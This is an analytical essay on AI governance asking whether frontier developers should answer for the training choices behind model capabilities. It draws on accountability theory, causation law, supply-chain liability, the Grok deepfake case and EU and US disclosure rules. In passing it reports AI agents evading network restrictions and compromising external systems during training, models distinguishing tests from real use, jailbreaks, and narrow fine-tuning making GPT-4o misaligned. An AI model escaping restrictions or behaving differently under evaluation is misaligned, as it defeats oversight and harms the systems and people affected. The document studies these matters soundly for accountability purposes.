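# Whether frontier AI developers should be accountable for the training choices that determine what their models can do

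## Training choices, model capabilities and what accountability means

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting text, answering scientific questions or writing software. It gets these abilities from training rather than from rules that programmers write. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs fit the examples and rewards that the developer supplies.

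Developers choose the examples and rewards used to train a model, although they don't program its abilities one by one. A training choice is a decision about data, rewards, tasks or methods that a developer makes before release and that affects what the model can do or tends to do. Whether developers should be accountable for these choices, as well as for how they sell and supervise the finished product, is a question in AI governance that draws on computer science, law and public administration theory.

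### How a developer makes a model

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, divide AI development into stages, from gathering data to maintaining a released product. The stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. The Mozilla Foundation's *The human decisions that shape generative AI* divides the people involved into "builders" and "data workers". Builders are the managers, coders and designers who decide what a model is for and how to trade performance against safety. Data workers write, label and rate material on the builders' instructions, often in precarious jobs. Builders make the training choices, though which builder makes which choice varies from company to company.

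Work starts with data. A team collects text, images and code, mostly from the internet, and filters it. This can look like housekeeping, but it settles what the model has a chance to learn. When Google's researchers made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a cleaned-up version of a huge public web archive, they threw out every page that contained a curly bracket, because they took curly brackets as a sign of programming code. A model that learned only from that corpus would see very little code. Developers who want a model to program therefore add a source such as GitHub, where programmers store their work. Data engineers and research leads usually take decisions of this kind, though the Mozilla Foundation points out that they often adopt a dataset that somebody else has already filtered. Filtering can also aim at danger: Bengio and colleagues list the removal of examples containing dangerous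 knowledge among its uses. (Copyright and privacy disputes over training data concern the rights that people hold in the data, which is a different question from what a model can do after learning from it.)

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. It may reply to a question with more questions, because on the web one question often follows another. The main decision is scale, meaning how large a model to train, on how much data, and with how much computing power. Increasing each of these tends to improve many abilities at once. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds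 of millions of dollars, and at that price the decision falls to senior executives, advised by their researchers.

Post-training then builds skills and shapes behaviour. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Data workers write example answers to sample requests, and developers train the base model on them. The workers then rank several of the model's own answers from best to worst. Developers use those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a human rater would prefer, and they adjust the main model until its answers score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model stops the main model from producing gibberish that happens to score highly.

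Another method replaces human raters with automatic scoring wherever a computer can check the answer. The model practises in a reinforcement learning environment, a set of automatically scored tasks such as programming exercises with tests, and is rewarded for success. The choice of tasks matters, and research leads typically make it with the product side's commercial aims in mind. A team that adds thousands of exercises in finding security flaws, and rewards each flaw found, is building that skill on purpose, though a model may gain some of it from general programming practice even without those exercises. These choices have recently become more important because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

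Safety training is a part of post-training that teaches the model to decline certain requests or to give deliberately unhelpful replies. Someone, usually on a safety or policy team, writes down which topics the model should refuse, and that choice determines what an ordinary user can get from it. Safety training does not reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining. The Mozilla Foundation notes that fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) can suppress toxic content from pretraining without completely removing it, partly because of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

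Developers usually alternate between testing and further post-training until they like the results, so although testing doesn't change the model directly, decisions about what to fix and when to stop shape the final product. Evaluation staff run the tests, and executives decide how to respond to the results. Those results depend a lot on how hard the testers try. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a commitment to test at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse the model, and to give testers the version with the fewest safety measures. Even careful testing could miss a dangerous ability because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

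Release is the last step. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish an open-weight model that anybody can download, run and modify. It also decides which tools to connect. A model that can browse the web and run code can do more than the same model in a plain chat window. Top management normally makes the release decision. Companies that sign the European Commission's code promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they have judged its large-scale risks acceptable.

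### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is what a model can do when someone competently tries to elicit it. A propensity is what the model tends to do unasked or under ordinary instructions. The European Commission's code lists deception as both, with the ability to deceive as a capability and a tendency to use that ability harmfully as a propensity. A model can be very able to deceive but have little tendency to do so harmfully. A safeguard limits the use of a capability that the model still has.

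Suppose three companies each train a model, and the concern is laboratory knowledge that would help someone make a virus more contagious.

- Company A filters the material out of its data. Its model never learned the material and cannot recite it, however cleverly a user asks. (It might still work some of it out from neighbouring biology, or use documents that a user supplies.)
- Company B leaves the material in and trains its model to refuse. The capability is there. The refusal is a safeguard, and it works by changing a propensity. Someone who finds a wording that gets round the refusal, a "jailbreak", gets the knowledge.
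- Company C's model has the knowledge and shares it, but only with people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. This safeguard sits outside the model and fails if the checking is sloppy or a password leaks.

A stranger who types in a simple request gets nothing from any of the three models, but a thief who copied the weights would get little from Company A's model and a great deal from the other two. The European Commission's code lists data filtering, refusal training and vetted access together as "safety mitigations". That is reasonable for a list of options, but when judging a training choice, there is a large difference between a model that lacks an ability and one that has it behind safeguards.

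Real products mix these approaches. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which had safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. That September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had kept this arrangement for the next version, with Mythos 5.1 open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

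That ability is also dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing it and breaking into it. Biology has the same problem. Signatories of the European Commission's code acknowledge that methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities are valuable, but take more technical effort than blunter ones.

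### What it means to be accountable

Most people approve of accountability, but the word is hard to define. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens compared the popular concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower one. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI have largely adopted this definition. *No One to Blame* (2026) and *LAAF* (2026), two recent papers on systems built around language models, both start from it. The definition has four parts: who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence.

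In any large organisation, it is hard to decide who should answer for a decision. One engineer writes a filter, another team picks the practice tasks, an executive approves the budget, and some of them may have left by the time a problem appears. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can deal with it by holding the organisation to account as a single body, by holding the person at the top to account, by treating every member as answerable for the whole, or by judging each individual on what they contributed. Courts and regulators often choose the first option, which saves them from having to establish who did what, and "the developer" in debates about AI normally means the company. The European Commission's code sets out a more detailed scheme for responsibility within the company. A board committee or similar body oversees how risk is handled, executives such as the head of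 research are responsible for the risk their work creates, and another executive, who must not also run research or products, monitors them.

The forum may be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or an organised part of the public. Several of these can judge the same training choice, each by its own standards. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, sorts what an account can cover into design, development and deployment. Training choices fall mostly under design and development, which include data strategy, model training and testing.

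The consequence can be a fine, a ban, an order to pay compensation or a ruined reputation. It need not follow, but Bovens insists that it must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Transparency is therefore not enough. A developer that publishes a long system card (its report on a model's training, testing and risks) is accountable only if somebody can question the contents and act on the answers.

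Accountability is easily confused with moral responsibility. Moral responsibility connects people to their acts in a way that makes it fair to praise or blame them, and it can be a matter for their own conscience. Accountability requires someone else to answer to. Novelli and colleagues hold that being accountable only to oneself is not being accountable at all. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be accountable without being responsible. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) contrasts the view that they cannot with Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can owe an account for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. On Nissenbaum's view, a developer could owe an explanation for an ability that nobody at the company wanted.

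Blame is a judgment that someone did wrong. An accounting can end in blame or in approval. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm, pay a penalty or obey a court order. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as part of accountability, which seems right, though it is only one part and "strict" liability can arise without fault. A developer might explain its choice of practice tasks to a regulator, convince the regulator that the choice was sound, and still owe money to an injured person under a strict liability rule. The developer would then have been accountable and liable without being blamed.

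Answering for a risk that a decision has created is also different from answering for a harm that has happened, because there is no victim, date or chain of events to trace, only the decision and an estimate of what might follow from it. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, covers both. It describes a chain that runs from information through independent evaluation to consequences, and it includes accountability for imposing unacceptable risks. Novelli and colleagues also allow for consequences that attach to decisions that have not yet had any effects, and give data strategy as an example.

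This is only a slight stretch of Bovens's definition, even though he regards accountability as retrospective by nature. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has already made the training choices and can account for them after the fact, even if no one has yet been harmed. The European Commission's code has separate procedures for before and after harm occurs: a report justifying the risk, due around the time a model goes on the market, and incident reports after something serious has gone wrong.

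### The questions an assessor must answer

This leaves open what a good training choice would have been. Lechterman argues that theories of accountability cannot supply the standards a forum should judge by, particularly where people still dispute those standards. Someone judging a real case needs to work through the following questions in order.

1. Does the developer's responsibility begin at training, or only later, when it releases the model or when somebody else misuses it?
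2. What did the developer actually choose, and what records or disclosures show it?
3. Did that choice produce the capability, or would the model have acquired it anyway?
4. Could the developer have foreseen the capability when it made the choice?
5. Could it have made a safer training choice at an acceptable cost?
6. What good does the capability do, and how much risk does it add beyond what existing tools and information already make possible?
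7. Which legal duties apply to the choice, who can enforce them, and what remedy fits?

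## Deciding whether responsibility begins at training

Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers is responsible for the break-in. The company that sold them access may share that responsibility, particularly if it ignored warnings. It is less obvious that anyone must also be held accountable for the earlier decision to train a model that could be used this way.

### The argument from control

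The case for saying that the developer must answer rests on five factual premises and a moral one.

1. The developer controls training. Nobody else picks the data, the practice tasks or the rewards.
2. It knows more than anyone else about what it did and what came out.
3. It makes money from the resulting abilities, or expects to.
4. It can change course before an ability exists more cheaply than anyone can contain the ability afterwards.
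5. If it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back.
6. Whoever controls a risk, knows most about it, gains from it and could cheaply reduce it ought to answer for it.

Evidence can support or undermine premises 1 to 5. It cannot settle premise 6, which is a claim about fairness.

Developers' control over training is the firmest of the facts. Even when they borrow a dataset that somebody else has filtered, borrowing it is a training choice, and no customer or user takes part in it. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, states the corresponding moral principle in the title of his 2026 essay, *Responsibility follows control*. He applies it to Drupal, where someone who runs a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud, and the project is not responsible merely because they used its code. The project is responsible for what it controls, such as how it handles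 reports of security holes. When Buytaert assigns duties for AI, he holds model creators responsible for "testing and release decisions" but leaves out training. His own principle implies that they are responsible for training too, since he lists it among the things they control.

The premise about knowledge holds only as a comparison, since a developer can know more about a model than anyone else and still not know very much. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a 2026 paper from BSA, a trade association of software companies, says that developers know how they built a model but usually not how customers use it, while customers know how they use it but usually not how it was built. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) adds that even the owners of frontier models only weakly understand the new abilities that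 appear with each revision.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. No company commits that much unless it expects to sell what the computing power produces. That expected revenue is a reason for the developer, rather than a stranger, to pay for the damage when things go badly, though it doesn't prove that the developer did anything wrong.

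In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues for scrutinizing data and training because decisions there are still easy to revise. A flaw in the guidelines that human raters follow reaches every copy of the model at once, so correcting it at the source saves thousands of customers from catching it separately. But Singhal also invokes David Collingridge's dilemma, that by the time people find out what a technology does, they can no longer alter it easily. The developer therefore knows least when it can act most easily. This doesn't defeat the argument, but much then depends on what the developer could have foreseen.

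The premise about open weights is true. Buytaert, who supports open release, accepts that a developer cannot recall every copy, monitor how people use them or ensure its safeguards stay in place. If an open-weight model made a catastrophe much easier, publication might be the last moment anyone had meaningful control. By July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he expected one to.

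Singhal's paper makes the most ambitious version of the argument. He writes that a model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it, although companies and lawmakers describe failures as things the model does, such as when it "goes rogue", evades control or undermines its safeguards. He compares training to the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which carries out an engineer's instruction to slow down after the engineer has gone home. Singhal argues that training delegates human judgement to a machine in the same way, except that it can also produce behaviour that none of the contributors expected. He uses the term "conscience fallacy" for the belief that a system is safe because somebody has installed a conscience in its most visible part.

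Taken literally, this would spread responsibility very widely, since a stranger whose forum posts ended up in the training data also contributed to the model's judgement. Singhal avoids that result by making people answerable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The developer had all three and the forum poster had none, so Singhal's argument ends up close to Buytaert's.

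The premises imply that a developer should be accountable for its training choices, but not that it should pay for every harm involving its model. Singhal comes close to the second position for developers that keep their methods secret. He would hold them accountable for every reported effect unless they could show that the model had not caused it. That goes too far. Anyone could start the process with a complaint, and although a company with good logs could sometimes clear itself, it would often have to prove a negative.

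### The misuser's free choice

Lawyers have an old reason for not holding a developer responsible when a criminal misuses its model. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes the rule from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book on causation. The "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person", who exploits a situation the first person created, normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, unless the two were acting together. The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought this followed from respect for human autonomy, because a sane adult who knows what they are doing and is under no pressure takes over responsibility from everyone who came before. Britain's highest court relied on Williams and on Hart and Honoré in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where one man supplied a drug and another chose to inject it and died. On the same reasoning, a company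 that trains a model to find software flaws has not caused the break-in that somebody else commits with it.

As an account of who is guilty of the crime, this seems right. But courts do not follow the rule consistently. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, the gunman is still responsible for the death, even though the officer acted voluntarily and may owe damages for carelessness. A doctor's negligent treatment usually doesn't excuse the attacker who put the patient in hospital. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid on a former partner, whose pain was so severe that he later obtained lawful euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge thought that the doctors' and the victim's decisions had ended her responsibility for the death. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the murder charge to a jury, which had to decide whether she could reasonably have foreseen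 his suicide. The jury did not convict her of murder, but the fact that the later choices were free did not decide the matter by itself.

The law can hold someone responsible for a harm even when another person acted last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that people are often responsible for giving others opportunities to do harm, and that in most legal settings a person can be responsible for a whole harm while being only one of its causes. Buytaert gives the example of a bar, which in many American states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar's liability does not reduce the customer's.

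The rule also applies only when someone else intervenes by free choice, and some AI harms involve no such person. A careless user who lets a model delete the wrong files has not made a deliberate and informed choice to do damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share models. No human directed the individual steps, so there was nobody whose free choice could relieve the developer of responsibility.

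If a developer is answering for a risk rather than for a crime that has already happened, there is no criminal yet. Before any attack has happened, a regulator can ask why a company rewarded its model for writing working attacks. If someone later misuses the model, their choice affects who should be punished or pay, and how large the developer's share should be.

### The deployer's decisions

The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a Washington think tank, raised a different objection in a comment to the NTIA, which was preparing its report on accountability. It argued that regulators should focus on operators, those who deploy algorithms, because operators make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects society.

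The think tank cites Boston's school buses as evidence. In 2018 researchers at MIT built an algorithm for the city that removed 50 of 650 buses, saved $5 million and spread convenient school hours more evenly between racial groups. Nothing was wrong with the algorithm, but the city dropped the plan after parents revolted, largely because it would have changed too many families' schedules at once. The think tank has a good point about systems like this one, built for a single job, because the outcome depends mostly on how people introduce them.

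Its other examples are less helpful to its case. It describes two housing authorities with error-free systems for handing out aid. One system minimises evictions, while the other gives as much help as possible to the family at greatest risk and then moves down the list. They help very different people because their designers chose different goals before the systems were switched on. A housing authority can order whichever goal it wants, but a firm that rents access to a frontier model gets one trained on the rewards that the developer chose. The think tank also reports that more than 700 companies relied on one supplier to screen job applications, and that sharing a tool in this way can produce more errors overall even when it is the most accurate one available. None of those companies could have corrected that on its own.

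The NTIA quoted the think tank in a footnote but rejected its conclusion. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a chapter of its report, it held that developers and deployers should both be accountable. It reasoned that developers have privileged knowledge and may be best placed to manage certain risks, but that deployers control the setting in which a model is used and nobody can identify every risk beforehand. Brown's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) adds that small businesses at the end of the chain may lack the access and skill to fix a problem in the model underneath their product.

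The objection is weakest for the dangers people fear most from frontier models. If a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack, the terrorist is the operator, so oversight of operators would depend on the terrorist's compliance.

### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, offered a more philosophical reason to doubt that makers can be responsible for what they make. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. People can meet this condition with an ordinary machine. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. Responsibility can't be divided this way for a machine that learns, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict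 what it will do.

He imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and knocks over a child. He says the programmer has changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms", whose contents nobody can read and check. He argues that blaming the maker would be unjust and that giving up such machines is unrealistic, so nobody is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

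Frontier models fit part of this description very well, because their developers do not write the abilities in and cannot identify them by inspecting the weights. But Matthias's hardest cases are machines that keep learning after delivery. The lift changes its behaviour once installed, so even a thorough factory test would soon be out of date. A frontier developer normally finishes training before release and can test the same weights that customers will use. The model may still behave differently when a customer connects it to new tools or documents, but its developer can know more about its behaviour in advance than the lift's manufacturer could.

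In a footnote about the lift, Matthias also concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling this type of machine without properly advertising its dangers. He describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose makers knew it would make mistakes and deliberately tilted it towards false alarms and away from missed cancers, which he thinks was the right choice. The makers couldn't predict which patients it would get wrong, but they could explain exactly how their training choice made it err more in one direction than the other.

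So any gap in responsibility only affects blame for particular acts. It doesn't remove the developer's responsibility for deciding to train a certain kind of model in a certain way. A developer that could not have foreseen an ability has a good defence against blame for it, but it would have to show this, which is part of accounting for its choices.

### Too many hands

Even if the developer should be held accountable, the problem of many hands remains. Dennis Thompson wrote about it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article about government. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability in computing, along with the habit of blaming the computer. Singhal thinks that trained models make matters worse because many people's work is merged into a single set of weights, which leaves only the model visible to blame.

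Thompson does not think that the problem excuses anyone. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses two tests for individuals: whether a person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was negligent. An executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when a company rewards staff for finishing quickly. Thompson also rejects the plea that someone else in the organisation would have done the same. If it excused one employee it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible for something that they all did. (Whole companies say something similar about their rivals, but that plea depends on how much risk their model adds to what is already available.)

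These tests extend blame further than most organisations do, but Thompson admits that they have limits. After a large disaster, the individual errors can look tiny beside the damage. His answer is to appoint people in advance to watch how the organisation makes decisions and change the process when the pattern looks dangerous. If they fail, it is clear who should answer for it. Such overseers need independence and inside knowledge, but the two conflict because insiders tend to learn the most from their friends. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply similar thinking to AI. They would name a senior person as responsible for each consequential decision before the company acts on it. They point out that release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, so the records of who is responsible must also cover earlier ones, such as which training environments the company filtered.

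Courts and regulators often avoid having to single out individuals by treating the company as a single body. Thompson objects to stopping there, because if only the company is ever penalized, the people who decide what to train have less reason to decide differently next time. When many people contribute to a model, it is hard to identify the responsible engineer, which raises a real problem of fairness to engineers. But that difficulty gives the company little reason to stay silent about what it trained.

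### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

Responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, as the bar and the drunk driver show, so a developer isn't less responsible because the deployer and the user are responsible too. Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose that each layer of the supply chain answer for its own contribution, and they say explicitly that making users accountable takes no blame away from developers. The table shows how these contributions differ in kind. It combines the divisions that Buytaert and BSA draw, with a separate row for anyone who trains a finished model further.

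| Actor | What it controls | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data, practice tasks, rewards, refusal training, testing, and whether and how to release | How it made the model and how the model performed in tests, but little about particular uses |
| Modifier | Further training, which may add abilities or remove refusals | What it changed, but little about the original training |
| Model host | Access to the files, checks on uploads, and what it tells people about a model's origin | What its checks found and what the uploader disclosed |
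| Deployer | Tools, data, permissions, human approval and logs | The setting, the results and the complaints, but little about training |
| User | The request, and what to do with the answer | Their own purpose |

One company often has several roles. When OpenAI runs its own chatbot, it is the developer, the host and the deployer, and it is accountable for all three.

Braham and van Hees, philosophers who study collective decisions, distinguish a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from "fragmented responsibility", in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmentation is tolerable, and probably unavoidable with AI, but the rules should prevent voids, which tend to occur where one company's work ends and another's begins.

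The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", and a company that modifies another developer's model can become one. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only what it changed. Under a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

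The one-third threshold is convenient because computing power is measurable, but it is a poor measure of danger. Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o a little further on a narrow set of insecure code. The model began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to assert that AI should enslave humans. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model also takes little computing power compared with frontier training. Whoever does it fully controls the change and knows exactly what they did, yet would fall far below the threshold. The original developer can say that the model it released still refused. Under the control principle, the modifier should answer for removing the refusals, and the developer should answer for releasing a model with an ability that only refusals held back.

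Product law has long dealt with similar problems, because most products contain parts made by someone else. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, makes a component supplier liable if the component is defective and causes harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into a product that became defective as a result. A company that only supplies sound bolts isn't liable for a badly designed ladder. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, unless the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the instructions that product's manufacturer gave. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers software and applies to products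 that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

When several companies in a supply chain are liable for the same damage, the Directive lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

When a frontier model has a dangerous ability, it is hard to decide whether the model is a defective component or whether the fault lies in how someone used a sound one. A developer that helps a customer design a product around its model, as large AI companies often do for important clients, can less easily argue that it merely supplied a component.

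### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which also owned the social network X. In the winter of 2025–26, X users asked it to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised versions, including some of children, without the subjects' consent. One researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in the peak hour. French prosecutors opened an investigation, and Ofcom, the British regulator, treated Grok as a system that X had a duty to design safely.

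Each picture resulted from decisions about both training and deployment. Training determined whether the model could undress the person in a photograph while keeping the face recognisable, and whether it tended to refuse. Deployment put the model inside a social network, let people use it on strangers' photographs, published the results in public replies and left requests without an effective filter. Most of the images would not have appeared if requests had been filtered well, or if the model had never learned to draw undressed people, so both kinds of choice were causes. The filter was probably the quicker remedy, and it would have blocked fewer legitimate uses, such as medical illustration. X responded by blocking certain prompts in some countries, which changed the deployment but not what the model was able to do.

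Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that regulators should stop treating such cases as a series of individual bad users and images. On this view, a company commits a violation by offering the public a way to make unlawful images without restrictions on access, regardless of what individual users do.

The argument is a strong answer to the claim that users were to blame. A person typed a request, and then the company's own computers made the picture and its network published it. The user's free choice came before the company's contribution, so it could hardly have broken the causal chain from that contribution to the harm. The law also recognises wrongs that need no victim, such as unlawful possession of a firearm, so the offer can coherently be called wrong even before anyone took it up. At that stage, "violation" may be the wrong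 word and "reckless creation of a risk" a better description, since no particular woman's rights are invaded until somebody makes a picture of her.

But the argument is about xAI's ungated offer of the capability, which is mostly a deployment choice. If xAI had kept the same model in its laboratory or put it behind a filter that worked, the capability would have been identical, but there would have been no ungated offer to object to. Just Security calls for regulators to "govern capabilities at the model level", yet its specific remedy for Grok is for X to extend its ban on certain prompts to users worldwide, which is a safeguard and doesn't change what the model can do.

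The same reasoning applies to training in two situations. If a developer publishes the weights, others can remove any safeguard that blocks an ability, so offering the model is nearly the same as offering the ability. And if no safeguard works well enough, the developer can avoid offering the ability only by not creating it or by keeping the model private. Just Security would extend its argument to models that can write malware or explain how to make dangerous substances. It may be right, but plenty of people have good reasons to study malware, while nobody defends the production of child abuse images as a useful by-product.

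xAI's training choices may still have been at fault. To judge them, an assessor would need to know which images the model learned from, whether anyone had considered removing some of them, and what xAI had trained it to refuse.

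## Finding out what the developer chose

xAI could presumably answer those questions about Grok from its own files. An outsider has only the finished model to go on, which is poor evidence of how xAI made it. Skill at finding security flaws, for example, looks much the same whether or not the developer trained for it on purpose.

An assessor therefore has to work backwards from the ability. They list the stages at which it could have entered the model and ask for the developer's records of each stage. They put the records in date order because it's easy to confuse what people knew when they decided with what they learned afterwards. The assessor then checks whether the records agree with each other and with how the model behaves.

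### The records that would settle it

| Record | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filter rules | What the model could have learned from, and what someone deliberately removed | Whether the model actually learned it |
| List of reinforcement learning environments, with task counts and scoring rules | Which skills the developer rewarded, and roughly how much practice each got | Which skills the model already had from pretraining |
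| Capability targets | That the company wanted the ability, if the target came before the training | Whether the training produced it |
| Ablation results (from training again without one ingredient) | How much that ingredient contributed | Whether the effect is the same at full scale, if the experiment used a smaller model |
| Written dissent | That somebody raised the risk, and when | Whether they were right |
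| Sign-off | Who decided, and what information they had | How seriously they took it |

Capability targets are probably the most revealing of these. If a planning document set a goal for a hacking benchmark six months before training began, the company could hardly call the skill an accident. The environment list is much less useful without the counts, because including ten tasks in writing attack code among a million others is a very different choice from including fifty thousand. When a developer says nothing about filtering, as is common with video models, an assessor cannot take even the first step.

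Software can produce much of this record automatically. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents repeatedly choose training data for a small model. For every attempt, the system saves the selection script, the list of chosen examples, a check for leaked test questions, the training output, the scores and the agent's notes, all under a code that identifies that exact version. A reader of one session's log can see that the agent tried selecting the longest answers and discarded the idea after the average score fell from 33.06 to 32.88. A frontier developer makes far more decisions, but the computers that run its experiments can log them too.

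Reasons are harder to record than actions. Kang and colleagues found that the agents' notes often gave respectable but generic goals, such as "increase diversity", without supporting evidence. People write such notes too. As AI systems take over more of the data work, an assessor should give more weight to the results available at the time than to the explanation in the notes.

Dissent may never be written down. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should document how they traded risks against benefits and why. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where people followed formal procedures while overlooking knowledge that made them uncomfortable. They argue that better records would also help developers, because a study involving judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field found that thorough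 documentation can reduce liability.

Records help a company in court if they show that it made careful decisions. A company that ignored a warning would do better without a record of it, and its lawyers know that. So I wouldn't expect companies to keep the most useful records voluntarily. Someone outside the company has to require them, and a gap in the records should count against a company that had a duty to keep them.

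### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the records an assessor needs. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of their training methods, key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind those choices, and what they designed the model to optimise for. The documentation must also explain where the data came from and how the provider filtered it. But the provider only has to hand it over at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

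The public gets a summary of the training data, written to a Commission template that suits copyright holders better than safety assessors. The summary lists large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and broadly describes licensed, user and synthetic data. A reader could learn that a model was trained on GitHub, but the provider doesn't have to list the tasks the model practised on.

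| Rule | What it requires about training | Who sees it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Methods, design choices and reasons, data sources and filtering | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Applies since August 2025; AI Office can enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: data summary | Main sources and kinds of training data | Everyone | Same dates; models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
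| EU Code of Practice | A form that includes how and why the provider made key design choices, plus a safety report | Mainly the AI Office | Voluntary |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of datasets, including whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them | Everyone | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but no list of data or practice tasks | Everyone, with redactions; incident reports go to the state | In force since January 2026 |
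| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports | The public and the state | Takes effect in January 2027 |

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and xAI sued at the end of 2025 to block it, arguing that it forced companies to give away trade secrets. SB 53 has penalties, but it mostly holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. Singhal objects that such laws reinforce an arrangement in which the company under scrutiny decides which risks are tolerable. In a suit filed in November 2026, California accused OpenAI of withholding incident records.

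In the EU, enforcement has started with requests for information. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty providers received them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one set of requests about safety and another about copyright and transparency, with the latter aimed especially at companies that had not published their data summaries.

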